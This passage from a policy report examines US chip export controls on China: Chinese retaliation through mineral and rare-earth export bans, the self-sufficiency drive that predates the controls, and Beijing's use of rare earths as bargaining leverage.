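Critics of the controls say that each restriction provokes another and pushes China toward self-sufficiency. The timing of some Chinese restrictions supports the first claim. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States one day after BIS announced new chip controls. In October 2025, it announced its broad rare-earth rules less than two weeks after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule.

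Chip controls didn't cause all of China's response. China restricted rare-earth exports in April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs and before BIS restricted the H20. China's ambition to make its own chips predates the controls. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and published its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017. The controls have probably made that effort more urgent and given Huawei a protected market. King's College London puts a recent Chinese state fund for AI, chips and quantum computing at about $138 billion.

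The US and Chinese governments have also kept talking. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, the same day the Remote Access Rule took effect.

The more practical worry is that China can use its rare-earth exports to bargain for looser controls. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to let Nvidia resume sales to get rare-earth shipments moving again. This is a problem for supporters of the controls as well as critics, because a strict rule will do little to limit China's computing power if Washington has to drop the rule in the next trade dispute.
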